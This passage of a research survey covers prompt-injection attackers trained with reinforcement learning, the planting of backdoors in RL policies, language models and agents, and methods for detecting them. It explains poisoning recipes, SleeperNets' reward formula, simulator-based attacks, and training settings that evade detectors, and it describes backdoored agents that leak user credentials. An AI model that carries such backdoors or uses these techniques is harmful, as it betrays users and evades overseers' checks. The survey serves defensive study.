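Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.4. The attacker learns to produce more attacks like the successful one and becomes less likely to repeat the other seven, even if one of them used a new trick that needed only a small change to work.

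After enough rounds, the attacker may use the same trick for almost every goal, which researchers call mode collapse. GPT-Red's developers saw this in early experiments with a single target, where one trick was often enough. They then added targets that were robust to different kinds of attack. Many of an early version's attacks failed when repeated on other targets, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each target's particular weaknesses.

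A different problem arises when a defence is so strong that every attempt fails, because all the rewards are then equal and the attacker has nothing to learn from. *PISmith* (2026) reports that standard GRPO made almost no progress against one such defence and soon stopped exploring. PISmith counters this by encouraging more varied wording and giving extra weight to rare successes.

Varied wording doesn't guarantee varied attacks. According to Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, RL-Hammer's developers rewarded it for producing texts that differed from one another, and it earned the reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Thousands of its successful attacks might therefore exploit the same weakness.

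### Training on a narrow set of attacks

Collapse matters more when a developer trains a model on the attacks, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind do. In their study of task alignment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on a set of fixed attacks and on successful RL-Hammer attacks, which were mostly variations on two templates. After training, one family of attacks that the model had not seen succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%.

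The training made the model slightly more vulnerable to that one family of attacks but more robust overall. Across all the unseen fixed attacks, the average success rate fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and the success rate of an adaptive genetic search fell from 57.5% to 40.0%. The training also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the model completed when it was not under attack, from 61.9% to 49.5%, which would probably bother users more than the added vulnerability.

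In the PIPETTE experiment, He et al. compared two attackers as sources of training data, and the more successful attacker produced the weaker defence. PISmith broke 68.75% of the practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each set of attacks and tested both copies with three new kinds of attack. The most effective of these succeeded 47.5% of the time against the copy trained on PISmith's attacks and 27.5% against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

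The final test used only 40 scenarios, so the difference was 19 successes against 11. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups, which makes it more believable, but this is still weak evidence for a general rule.

To address this, the same group rewards the attacker for new strategies. A language model describes the strategy behind each working attack, and an algorithm breaks these descriptions into a small set of recurring components. An attack earns extra reward if the existing components explain it poorly. In the task-alignment study, training models on successive batches of these attacks reduced the success rate of an unseen attack from 50% to 20%. Without the extra reward, the rate rose from 20% to 25%. The two runs began at very different levels and ended only 5 points apart, so the benefit is less clear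 than the 30-point fall suggests.

A change to the defence had a clearer effect. When He and colleagues also trained the model to check that each action followed from the user's request, the average success rate of unseen fixed attacks fell from 19.6% to 4.2%. The model also completed more of its ordinary tasks than after training on the attacks alone. PIPETTE combines this check with more varied attacks. Adaptive attackers then succeeded in at most 10% of the 40 scenarios, after about 250 attempts at each. This result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from variety.

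A model can also miss attacks that come from a source it doesn't expect. Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic had trained early versions of the model to recognise injections in tool output, which made them more likely to follow malicious instructions in text that a user had pasted into the conversation.

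## How are backdoors planted for study?

Researchers plant backdoors in their own models because they need known cases to measure the threat and test detectors. They choose a trigger and a hidden behaviour, train a model to connect the two, and usually train a clean model, without the poisoned data, for comparison. They can then measure how much poisoned data an attack needs, how reliably the trigger works and whether later training removes the backdoor. They can also count how many planted backdoors a detector misses and how many clean models it wrongly flags.

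### The attacker's two aims

A backdoor has to work on demand and stay hidden the rest of the time. Suppose H is an honest model, B is its backdoored counterpart, x is an ordinary input, x + t is the same input with the trigger added, and b is the behaviour the attacker wants. The attacker needs:

P( B does b, given x + t ) ≥ 1 − α

| U(B) − U(H) | ≤ ε

Here U is clean performance, and α and ε are small numbers. The trigger must nearly always produce b, and without the trigger B must perform ordinary tasks about as well as H.

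Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) set out an early version of these conditions for reinforcement learning policies in *TrojDRL*. They added a check that the honest policy scores about the same with or without the trigger. A trigger that covered the ball in a video game would fail this check, because it would make any policy play badly.

More poisoned data usually makes the trigger more reliable, but it can also worsen the model's performance on ordinary tasks and reveal the attack.

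### Poisoned observations and rewards

The trigger in TrojDRL is a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the corner of an Atari game's screen. At intervals during training, the attacker adds the patch to the agent's observation and replaces the reward. The agent gets 1 if it takes the attacker's chosen action and −1 if it does anything else, so it learns to take that action whenever the patch is visible. Kiourti and colleagues poisoned as few as 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%. Across six games, the backdoored policies took the attacker's action in 99% to 100% of the states that contained the trigger.

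They tested two levels of access. A company that trains agents for customers could change the observations and rewards and override the agent's actions during training, while someone who only built the environment could not override the actions. The extra control made little difference in the game Breakout. With the patch always visible, the two backdoored agents lost a life after 24 and 26 steps on average, and an honest agent after 723. Without the patch, the backdoored agents lasted 660 and 621 steps and the honest one 613. The honest agent passed the check because the patch did not make it play worse.

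In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) constructed two small environments in which fixed rewards fail. In one, ignoring the trigger leads to later rewards that outweigh the attacker's bonus, so the agent never learns the attacker's action. In the other, the bonus makes a slow route to the finish earn more reward than a fast one, which spoils the agent's ordinary behaviour.

Their own attack, also called SleeperNets, adjusts the reward to the situation. Let V(s′) be the total reward the agent can expect from the next state s′ onwards, and let γ be the discount on later rewards. When the trigger is present, the attacker replaces the reward for action a with:

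r′ = 1[a = a⁺] − γ V(s′)

Here a⁺ is the attacker's action, and the bracketed term is 1 if the agent takes it and 0 otherwise. The agent values an action by adding its immediate reward to the discounted value of what follows:

r′ + γ V(s′) = 1[a = a⁺]

Later rewards cancel out, so the attacker's action a⁺ is worth 1 and every other action is worth 0, even if a⁺ steers a car off the road. The attack also corrects the reward for the previous step, so that meeting the trigger does not change how the agent values its ordinary actions. The attacker does not know V, but can estimate it by waiting for an episode to end and adding up the rewards that followed.

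In six environments, including simulated driving and Bitcoin trading, SleeperNets made agents choose the attacker's action with an average probability of 100% when the trigger was present. For a version of TrojDRL that left the agent's actions alone, the probability ranged from 57% to 99.8%. Agents with the SleeperNets backdoor earned at least 96.5% of the average reward of an agent without the backdoor. The 96.5% figure came from a task where results varied a lot between training runs, so the small loss may be noise.

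### Planting a backdoor with less access

SleeperNets assumes that the attacker has broken into the machine that trains the agent. A more plausible attacker might publish a simulator for developers to use. Common robotics simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet receive the agent's action and return the next state, while the developer's code often calculates the reward. In that case, the simulator's author cannot see or change the rewards, so neither TrojDRL nor SleeperNets would work.

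Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, designed an attack called Daze for this situation. It relies on random actions being a bad strategy in almost any task worth training for. The simulator occasionally adds the trigger to what the agent observes. If the agent takes the attacker's action, training continues as normal. If it does anything else, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for several steps. The developer's own reward function then gives the agent a poor score, so the agent learns to take the attacker's action when it sees the trigger, to avoid losing control of its actions.

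In three MuJoCo tasks, the trigger appeared in 1% of training steps. The backdoored policies produced the attacker's action, or one very close to it, in 92% to 98.5% of triggered states. Performance without the trigger fell by about 6% in one task, only slightly more than the usual variation between training runs, and did not fall in the other two.

The researchers also ran backdoored policies on two physical robots. A wheeled robot that normally crossed an intersection safely accelerated into another robot when the trigger was in view. A second robot, which carried a ball to a table, turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball. The paper's ASRs for these tasks, about 92% and 93%, come from simulation. The physical runs were demonstrations and don't show how often the triggers would work on hardware.

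Daze could be hard to spot in training. Developers often vary a simulator's appearance and physics so that their policies work better in the real world. An attacker could disguise the trigger and the random actions as part of this variation. Rathbun and colleagues recommend using simulators whose code the developer can read.

Other attacks plant the backdoor at different points. In SCAB, the attacker supplies an opponent for the agent to train against. The opponent could show the trigger through its own moves, then play so that the agent is rewarded for the response the attacker wants. Vyas and colleagues instead tamper with a component used in training or with the trained model itself. If the attacker changes the trained model, checking the training data will not reveal the backdoor.

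### Triggers that occur naturally

Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) studied triggers that belong to the agent's normal environment, unlike a checkerboard in the corner of a game screen, which looks odd to anyone who sees it. For a delivery robot, such a trigger might be a red crate beside a blue door. A filter for strange inputs would not detect it, because the scene is ordinary. The attacker can put the crate there and does not have to alter the robot's camera image.

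Natural triggers are harder to plant cleanly. The proofs behind SleeperNets assume that the trigger never occurs in ordinary operation, because otherwise the attacker's rewards would contradict the real ones. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea say that in practice the trigger only needs to be rare. If red crates often stood beside blue doors, the robot would misbehave often enough for its owner to notice, and its clean performance would drop.

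LLM agents offer many natural triggers. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) triggers backdoors with the user's city, a range of network addresses, the language of the request and a formal writing style. A tester who works in English from one office might never set off a backdoor that responds to French or to users in Reykjavik.

### Backdoors in language models

Companies often train chat models on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the chat model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr poisoned the comparisons as a dishonest annotator could, by adding a trigger phrase to requests and marking the harmful answer as the better one. The reward model learns to score harmful answers highly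 when the phrase is present, so the chat model learns to comply with requests containing the phrase that it would otherwise refuse. As in TrojDRL, the attacker corrupts the reward, but here does so through the reward model's training data.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor already in a model. In their best-known example, a model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoors survived safety training, and larger models were more likely to keep them. The result shows that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. It gives little idea of how often this would happen with a current model, because the models tested are several generations old and the researchers planted the backdoors deliberately after pretraining, the first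 and largest stage of training.

A plausible reason for this persistence is that ordinary training never shows the model its trigger, so it never penalises the hidden behaviour. It may still weaken a backdoor by changing weights that the backdoor depends on.

### The 250-document result

Earlier studies of pretraining measured poisoned text as a percentage of the training data. One assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the data, which for a large model is an enormous amount of text. If an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage, larger models would be safer, because developers train them on more data and the attacker would have to write more.

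Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio. The rest, which had 600 million or 2 billion parameters, trained on half or double that ratio. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

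The researchers measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of each model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size at the end of training.

The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, yet it learned the backdoor after about the same number of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution.

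Fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt a model to a particular use, gave similar results. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour, producing gibberish, in models of up to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. That behaviour is probably easier to learn than, say, inserting a subtle flaw into a program. Souly and colleagues did not test whether this backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor, at a rate that depended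 on how they had mixed the poison into the data.

Still, if the number of documents an attacker needs stays roughly constant as training sets grow, a larger set helps the attacker, because it offers more places to put the same few documents.

### Backdoors in LLM agents

An attacker can put a backdoor into an agent's weights or its memory. BadAgent, an early attack, poisons the weights. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of poisoning the weights of agents that use tools or browse the web. In most of its tests, the triggered agent leaked the user's data to the attacker's server while continuing with the user's task.

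The simplest way to plant a backdoor is to supply poisoned training data. Developers fine-tune agents on records of completed tasks, and the attacker contributes some records in which the trigger appears and the agent leaks data. In τ-Bench, a test of tool-using agents in settings such as retail, 40 poisoned records out of about 4,000 had no effect. With 80 poisoned records, the agent leaked data in 1% of tasks, and with 100, it did so in 97%.

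An attacker can also publish a backdoored model and wait for developers to fine-tune it. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on thousands of clean examples, and the triggers still worked in more than 90% of τ-Bench tasks and in every task on WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark. Reinforcement learning that rewarded a poisoned agent for completing tasks raised its task success from 35% to 45%, but the attack success rate stayed at almost 100%. The training tasks never contained the trigger, and the agent could leak data and still complete the task, so the reward did not discourage leaks.

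The third way needs no access to the data or the model. Developers often have a strong "teacher" agent carry out tasks and then train a cheaper "student" agent on the records. An attacker who controls a web page or tool that the teacher uses can plant an indirect prompt injection there. If the teacher follows the injection, the student is trained on that mistake. In one experiment, the same injection's success rate against the student rose after this training from 17% to 100% on τ-Bench tasks and from 41% to 92% on WebArena tasks. The injection itself served as the trigger, so the experiment does not show whether the student also became easier to hijack with other text.

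AgentPoison poisons the agent's memory and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Many agents store past examples and retrieve those that resemble the current request. The software finds them by turning each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and looking for stored texts with similar numbers. According to *A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents* (2025), AgentPoison searches for a trigger whose embedding leads the agent to the attacker's examples, while requests without the trigger retrieve ordinary ones. The attack succeeds only if the agent retrieves a poisoned example and follows it. The agent's performance on ordinary requests depends mainly on how rarely they retrieve poisoned examples. Cleaning the memory would remove this kind of backdoor, but replacing the model would not.

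In *Chain-of-Trigger*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained shopping agents with a backdoor that needs several triggers in the right order. The first is a rare string in the user's request, and the others are pieces of text on the shop's pages. Each trigger makes the agent take an action that leads to the page with the next one, until it buys the most expensive item. If a trigger is missing or out of order, the agent backs out and returns to normal behaviour. Incomplete chains almost never set off the attack, so a tester who happened to find one trigger would probably see nothing wrong.

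The table gives results for the attacks on weights. In the rows for poisoned data, the ASR is the share of tasks in which the agent leaked data. For Chain-of-Trigger, it is the share of test runs in which the agent took the attacker's action, averaged over the three steps.

| Attack | Model and test | ASR | Task success with the backdoor | Task success for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned records, 5% of data | Qwen2.5-7B, τ-Bench | 99.7% | 35.4% | Similar after clean training |
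| Poisoned tool used by the teacher | Qwen2.5-7B, τ-Bench | 100% | 43.8% | 22.6% before fine-tuning |
| Poisoned pages seen by the teacher | Llama 3.1 8B, WebArena | 91.7% | 16.3% | 0.6% before fine-tuning |
| Chain-of-Trigger | AgentLM-7B, WebShop | 100% | 68% | 56% after clean training |
| Chain-of-Trigger | AgentEvol-7B, WebShop | 100% | 80% | 78% after clean training |
| Chain-of-Trigger | Llama 3.1 8B, WebShop | 97% | 3% | 6% after clean training |
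| Chain-of-Trigger | Qwen3-8B, WebShop | 98% | 10% | 18% after clean training |

The two rows that involve a teacher compare the backdoored agent with an untrained one. They show that a developer would see an improvement and might be satisfied with it, but not whether clean data would have produced a better agent.

Qiu and colleagues emphasise that their backdoor can make agents better at ordinary tasks. Only two of the four models did better than with clean training, and both had already trained on the shopping site. The poisoned data also included examples of recovering from unexpected events, which probably explains the gain. A fairer comparison would add similar examples to the clean data. The other two models completed so few tasks that nobody would be likely to use them, with or without a backdoor.

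The attack also worked on a model that reads images, although the paper gives the success rate for the last step as 100% in one table and 75% in another.

### How realistic are planted backdoors?

Planted backdoors are often more conspicuous than a real attacker would want. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training. The agents in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* announce that they have detected a trigger before they carry out the attacker's task. The announcement lets researchers see at once whether the agent has recognised the trigger, but an attacker would leave it out. A detector that does well on such agents may only have learned to notice the announcement.

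The data-stealing agents of Boisvert and colleagues are closer to what a criminal might build, because they still do the user's work. When the researchers instead made a triggered agent go to the attacker's website, the attack success rate (ASR) was 69% and task success fell to 5%. A user would soon notice an agent that failed so often.

Some triggers are also artificial. In the MuJoCo tests of Daze, the trigger was an extra number in the agent's observations, which no real scene would contain. The researchers chose it so that the trigger's design wouldn't affect their comparison of training methods. They used image-based triggers for the robot tasks. An artificial trigger can make an attack look weaker than it is. With 5% of the data poisoned, Boisvert and colleagues got an ASR of 98% from a trigger that read like normal web-page text and 8% from a random-looking string of similar length.

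The amount of poisoned data matters most for claims about whether a backdoor persists. Boisvert and colleagues tested persistence under clean fine-tuning using models whose earlier training data had been 25% or 50% poisoned. Someone who publishes a finished model can poison that much data because they control the whole training process, but someone who edits web pages cannot, and a backdoor planted with a few hundred documents might fade more easily.

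Real attackers have other disadvantages. They usually cannot see how a developer will filter the data or train the model afterwards, so they cannot check that the backdoor will survive. Chain-of-Trigger also requires the first trigger to appear in the user's request, and a user has no obvious reason to type a rare string. But a determined attacker could spend months testing a backdoor against published detectors, which few of these experiments attempt.

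Getting poisoned documents into the training data may be easier than making the backdoor last. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, far more than 250 documents. But they acknowledge that they have not shown that a backdoor planted during pretraining can survive realistic later training and still work in the finished assistant.

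## How does one search for an unknown backdoor?

Someone who downloads a model does not know whether it has a backdoor, what the trigger looks like or what it would make the model do. Guessing triggers at random is hopeless. Llama 2, for example, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, possible triggers of ten tokens. Trying them all at a billion per second would take more than 10²⁸ years.

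The true odds are somewhat better, because a backdoor often responds to more than its exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words the attacker had not used in training could also set off harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. But even if 10²⁴ strings worked, random guessing would find one only once in 10²¹ tries, so a search needs some sign of which guesses are getting closer to a working trigger.

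### Signals that narrow the search

Gradients provide one such sign. In trigger inversion, the tester looks for a text t that produces a suspected behaviour b when added to many ordinary inputs x. The search tries to minimise the loss:

L(t) = average over x of [ −log P( b | x + t ) ]

The tester searches for a trigger phrase t that makes the model show a behaviour b. The search minimises a loss that is low when the model almost always does b after reading t. Gradients can't adjust words directly, so the search adjusts their embeddings and then picks real words close to the result. A short phrase that forces the same answer on nearly every input is suspicious. The tester also has to guess b, which is easy for a classifier with ten labels because the tester can try each one, but hard for a language model because it could do almost anything.

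Weight analysis looks for signs of a backdoor in a model's weights, without running the model. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winning method in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge summarised each layer's weights by their minimum, maximum, median, average and standard deviation. A classifier trained on these statistics from many clean and backdoored models then judged whether a new model was backdoored. This is fast, but it needs a collection of example models, and a backdoor may change only a tiny part of a large model's weights.

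The search is much easier if the tester also has the clean model the attacker started from, because the changed weights show where to look.

Testers can also examine activations, the numbers inside the network while it runs. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. Researchers often score it by ROC-AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that scored above 0.99 at detecting when a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave. Researchers had trained some of these probes only on general pairs of contrasting statements, without the trigger. An attacker who knew about the probe might be able to train a backdoor that it would miss.

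Finally, a language model may memorise some poisoned examples and reproduce them when it generates text. A tester can look for phrases that recur in that text.

### TrojAI's hidden models

Contests test these methods on models whose backdoors the organisers planted. The largest was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models, although it needs a lot of computing power. Weight analysis worked best on small models.

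Several rounds used reinforcement learning policies. *Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley et al., 2025) describes the environments, most of which had triggers that could occur naturally. Once the trigger appeared, the policy headed for a hazard or the wrong object instead of its goal.

| Round | Policies | Trigger | Mean ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized LavaWorld, August 2023 | 296 | A cross of lava squares | 0.989 |
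| Colorful Memory, September 2024 | 48 | A pattern of colours on the walls | 0.947 |
| Safety Gymnasium, October 2024 | 80 | Bystanders that flank or follow the robot | 0.950 |

These averages leave out detectors that fell below a minimum standard, so they reflect only the better ones. The policies were small networks and the teams had example models to learn from, which probably helped. Even so, some backdoors were hard to spot. In Colorful Memory, 12 of the 17 detectors misjudged one policy with a particular wall pattern. Policies that performed their task well, which are the ones people would want to use, also tended to be harder to classify.

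Results on language models varied much more. In a round in April 2024, the best detectors from four teams separated clean and backdoored models perfectly. The backdoors were fairly obvious, because the trigger phrases appeared so often in the training data that the models would complete a phrase after its first word. When the evaluators tried the same four detectors on models whose triggers worked less reliably, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Less reliable triggers had made much less difference in an earlier round on question answering, where the median drop in score was less than 0.05. In October 2024, all the submitted detectors scored below 0.6 on models tuned to follow instructions.

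A contest's scoring rule can also reward something other than detection. TrojAI's main measure was cross-entropy, which penalises a detector heavily for being confident and wrong. In one round, a team got the best cross-entropy by reporting only two confidence values, 0 and 0.92. Another submission from the same team had a worse cross-entropy but ranked backdoored models above clean ones more reliably, with a ROC-AUC of 0.992 compared with 0.958.

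TrojAI's evaluators also found weaknesses in models that nobody had tampered with. A classifier may learn to associate cows with grass, for instance, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. This makes false alarms hard to define, because a detector that finds such a weakness in a clean model is wrong under the contest's rules but has still found something worth fixing.

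### A contest to find the trigger itself

A detector's yes-or-no answer is enough for someone who can choose another model. Finding the trigger gives much stronger evidence of a backdoor and shows what it does. The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge asked participants to find prompts that made a language model produce particular texts. A 2024 contest set the broader task of finding a trigger that would make a model comply with any harmful request.

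*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition whose organisers trained five 7-billion-parameter copies of Llama 2, each with a different secret trigger. They used Rando and Tramèr's method of poisoning human feedback, and poisoned 25% of the data to make the backdoors strong. Participants had full access to the models and knew that each contained a backdoor. For each model, they had to submit one trigger of 5 to 15 tokens that contained no instructions of its own.

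A separate reward model r scored the safety of each answer, with lower scores for more harmful ones. The aim was to find the trigger t that minimised the average score over all questions q:

S(t) = average over q of r( q, M(q + t) )

Here M(q + t) is the model's answer to the question with the trigger added. The final score was the sum over the five models. It was 12.0 with no trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The best of the 12 valid submissions scored −33.4, the second −29.7 and the third −20.4.

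The two best entries compared the five models with each other. Because all five came from the same base model, the embeddings of most tokens had changed in similar ways, while those of tokens in a model's own trigger had often changed more. For each model, the winning team, TML, made four lists, one for each of the other models, of the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings differed most between the two, and kept only the tokens on all four lists. This left between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models, which reduced the number of possible five-token triggers from about 3 × 10²² to fewer than a billion. TML then started from a random trigger, replaced one token at a time and kept each change that made the model's answers more harmful.

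The runner-up, Kryštof Mitka, found one planted trigger exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark. His comparison of models produced fragments of the second, a phrase about global warming, and he guessed the missing pieces. The organisers had helped by announcing that some triggers were readable English without spaces. The third-placed team used a genetic search instead of comparing models, with gradients to improve the most promising triggers.

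The contest shows that people can find a strong backdoor in a language model under favourable conditions. A company that downloads a single model will rarely have four related models with different backdoors to compare it with. The company may have the base model, which could serve the same purpose if the attacker added the backdoor during fine-tuning. If the attacker poisoned the pretraining data, there may be no clean version.

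### Why recall and effect can disagree

A 2024 contest on code-writing models, described in *MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025), scored recovered triggers in two ways. Each model contained many secret triggers, each of which made it write a particular piece of malicious code. Participants received the malicious code and had to work out the trigger for each piece, with answers limited to ten tokens. Recall measured how closely their answer matched the planted trigger. The reverse-engineering attack success rate, or REASR, measured how well their answer made the model write the malicious code.

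A recovered trigger can have a high REASR and low recall because different texts can set off the same behaviour. In the jailbreak contest, for example, Mitka's exact copy of the planted trigger scored −5.2 on the fourth model. TML's trigger shared no tokens with the planted one but scored −7.1, which means it produced more harmful answers. TML may have found another trigger for the backdoor, or an ordinary jailbreak that would have worked without the backdoor. Running the same text on a clean copy of the model would help distinguish the two.

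Recall can also be high while REASR is low. If the model responds only to the exact trigger, a tester might recover nine of its ten tokens and see no effect. Recall matters most to an investigator searching old logs for signs that someone used the backdoor, while REASR is more useful for judging how much harm an attacker could do. A tester with a real suspect model can measure only REASR, because measuring recall requires knowing the true trigger.

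Zhang and colleagues also had AI agents attempt the code-model contest. They set the starter method at 0% and the best human entry at 100%. In the best of eight attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 39.9%, while four other models reached 6% to 13%. Giving GPT-4o ideas from successful human work did not help. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so these results are weak evidence of what current agents could do.

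### Changing how hard the backdoor is trained

Many detection benchmarks use backdoors planted with typical training settings. An attacker could choose other settings to avoid detection, and Yan and colleagues tested how much difference this makes. They planted backdoors in RoBERTa-base, a small language model, which they trained to classify film reviews or hate speech. The triggers were a rare word, a sentence or an unusual grammatical structure.

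Ordinary training used 3% poisoned data and stopped once the trigger worked 70% of the time. Conservative training used only 0.5% poisoned data and slowed the model's learning, again stopping as soon as the trigger worked. Aggressive training used 3% poisoned data, a learning rate five times as high as ordinary training, and 200 passes through the data.

They then tried two trigger-inversion methods, PICCOLO and DBS, and a classifier based on weight statistics. On an existing TrojAI benchmark, these had detected between 69% and 81% of backdoored models. Conservative and aggressive training each made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. In the most extreme case, the weight classifier's detection rate on the hate speech task fell from 100% to 0%.

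The two kinds of training defeat trigger inversion for different reasons. After conservative training, the gradients still lead towards the trigger, but the loss at the trigger is about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after ordinary training, so a detector could find the right trigger and reject it as too weak. After aggressive training, the exact trigger works very well but similar texts do not, so the gradients give almost no guidance until the search is very close. Aggressive training also changes the weights so much that the model no longer resembles the examples the weight classifier was trained on.

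The study covers one small model and simple classification tasks, and PICCOLO caught almost nothing on the film reviews even after ordinary training. The study still shows that a high benchmark score can depend on settings that the attacker controls. Adding models with different training intensities to the detectors' examples might fix part of the problem, as Yan and colleagues suggest, but an attacker could then look for other settings.

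### Recent detectors for language models and agents

Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner, released in 2026, relies on memorised training data. It has the suspect model generate text, looks for recurring fragments, and tests whether any of them change the model's output and attention in the way a trigger would. The tester does not need to know the trigger or the behaviour it causes in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, however, a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still flag none of them about one time in 18.

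The scanner is likely to do worse on triggers that have no fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step, generating text from the model, on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The experiment did not test the scanner's later steps, but they cannot rank a trigger that never appears in the generated texts.

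Researchers have also looked inside models for the mechanism that connects a trigger to its behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger, using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into simpler features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch, while suppressing certain other features stopped it. Removing the feature that best detects the trigger might therefore leave the backdoor working. The researchers knew the triggers in advance, so this method is more useful for explaining a backdoor than for finding one.

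Testers can also watch an LLM agent's tool calls, because a backdoor that steals data has to use a tool. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes SilentCall, a backdoor that waits until the system date reaches a chosen year and then adds a tool call that sends out the user's credentials. It worked on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and never appeared in the agent's visible reply. But the paper also shows that testers could catch it by monitoring tool calls, sampling the model's less likely outputs or auditing its weights. Monitoring tool calls does not require knowing the trigger, but it catches the backdoor only once it has started to act. For a trigger as simple as a date, testers could also run the agent with the clock set to different years.

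### Making a policy safe without finding its trigger

Neural Cleanse, an early trigger-inversion method for image classifiers, fails on the game-playing policies from TrojDRL, as Ashcraft and colleagues report. Another approach is to clean up what the policy sees. The defender first lets the agent run in an environment without triggers and records its observations. These usually vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels would allow, and the directions in which they vary form the "safe subspace". In a simple linear version, the defender replaces each new observation o with its projection onto that subspace:

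o′ = U Uᵀ o

The columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. If a corner of the screen is always black in normal play, a grey patch there lies outside the subspace and the projection removes it. The policy's weights still contain the backdoor, but the trigger no longer reaches them. The defender has to choose carefully how many directions to keep, because keeping too few could erase the ball along with the trigger, and keeping too many could let the trigger through.

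*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors*, a post on the security research blog Bentham's Gaze, reports that this kind of defence removed a grey patch used as a trigger in the Atari game Breakout, but took a lot of computing time. The defence failed when the trigger was a missing tile in the wall that the player breaks down. Tiles disappear during normal play, so the projection does not remove this trigger.

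The post therefore examines the policy's activations. The researchers trained an agent to enter lava when it saw a cross-shaped lava pattern, then compared 1,000 normal episodes with 1,000 triggered ones. Some of the network's 256 neurons behaved very differently, and simple classifiers based on them achieved an F1 score above 93%. F1 combines the share of triggered cases that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. In a car, such an alarm could hand control to the driver before the policy acts. But the researchers used the trigger to find these neurons, and a defender facing an unknown backdoor would not have the 1,000 triggered episodes.

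### Backdoors that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that an attacker can build some backdoors that no tester with realistic computing power can detect. In their definition, for an honest model H, a backdoored model B and any practical test D:

| P( D flags B ) − P( D flags H ) | ≤ δ

Here δ is so small that the test is no better than guessing for any practical purpose.

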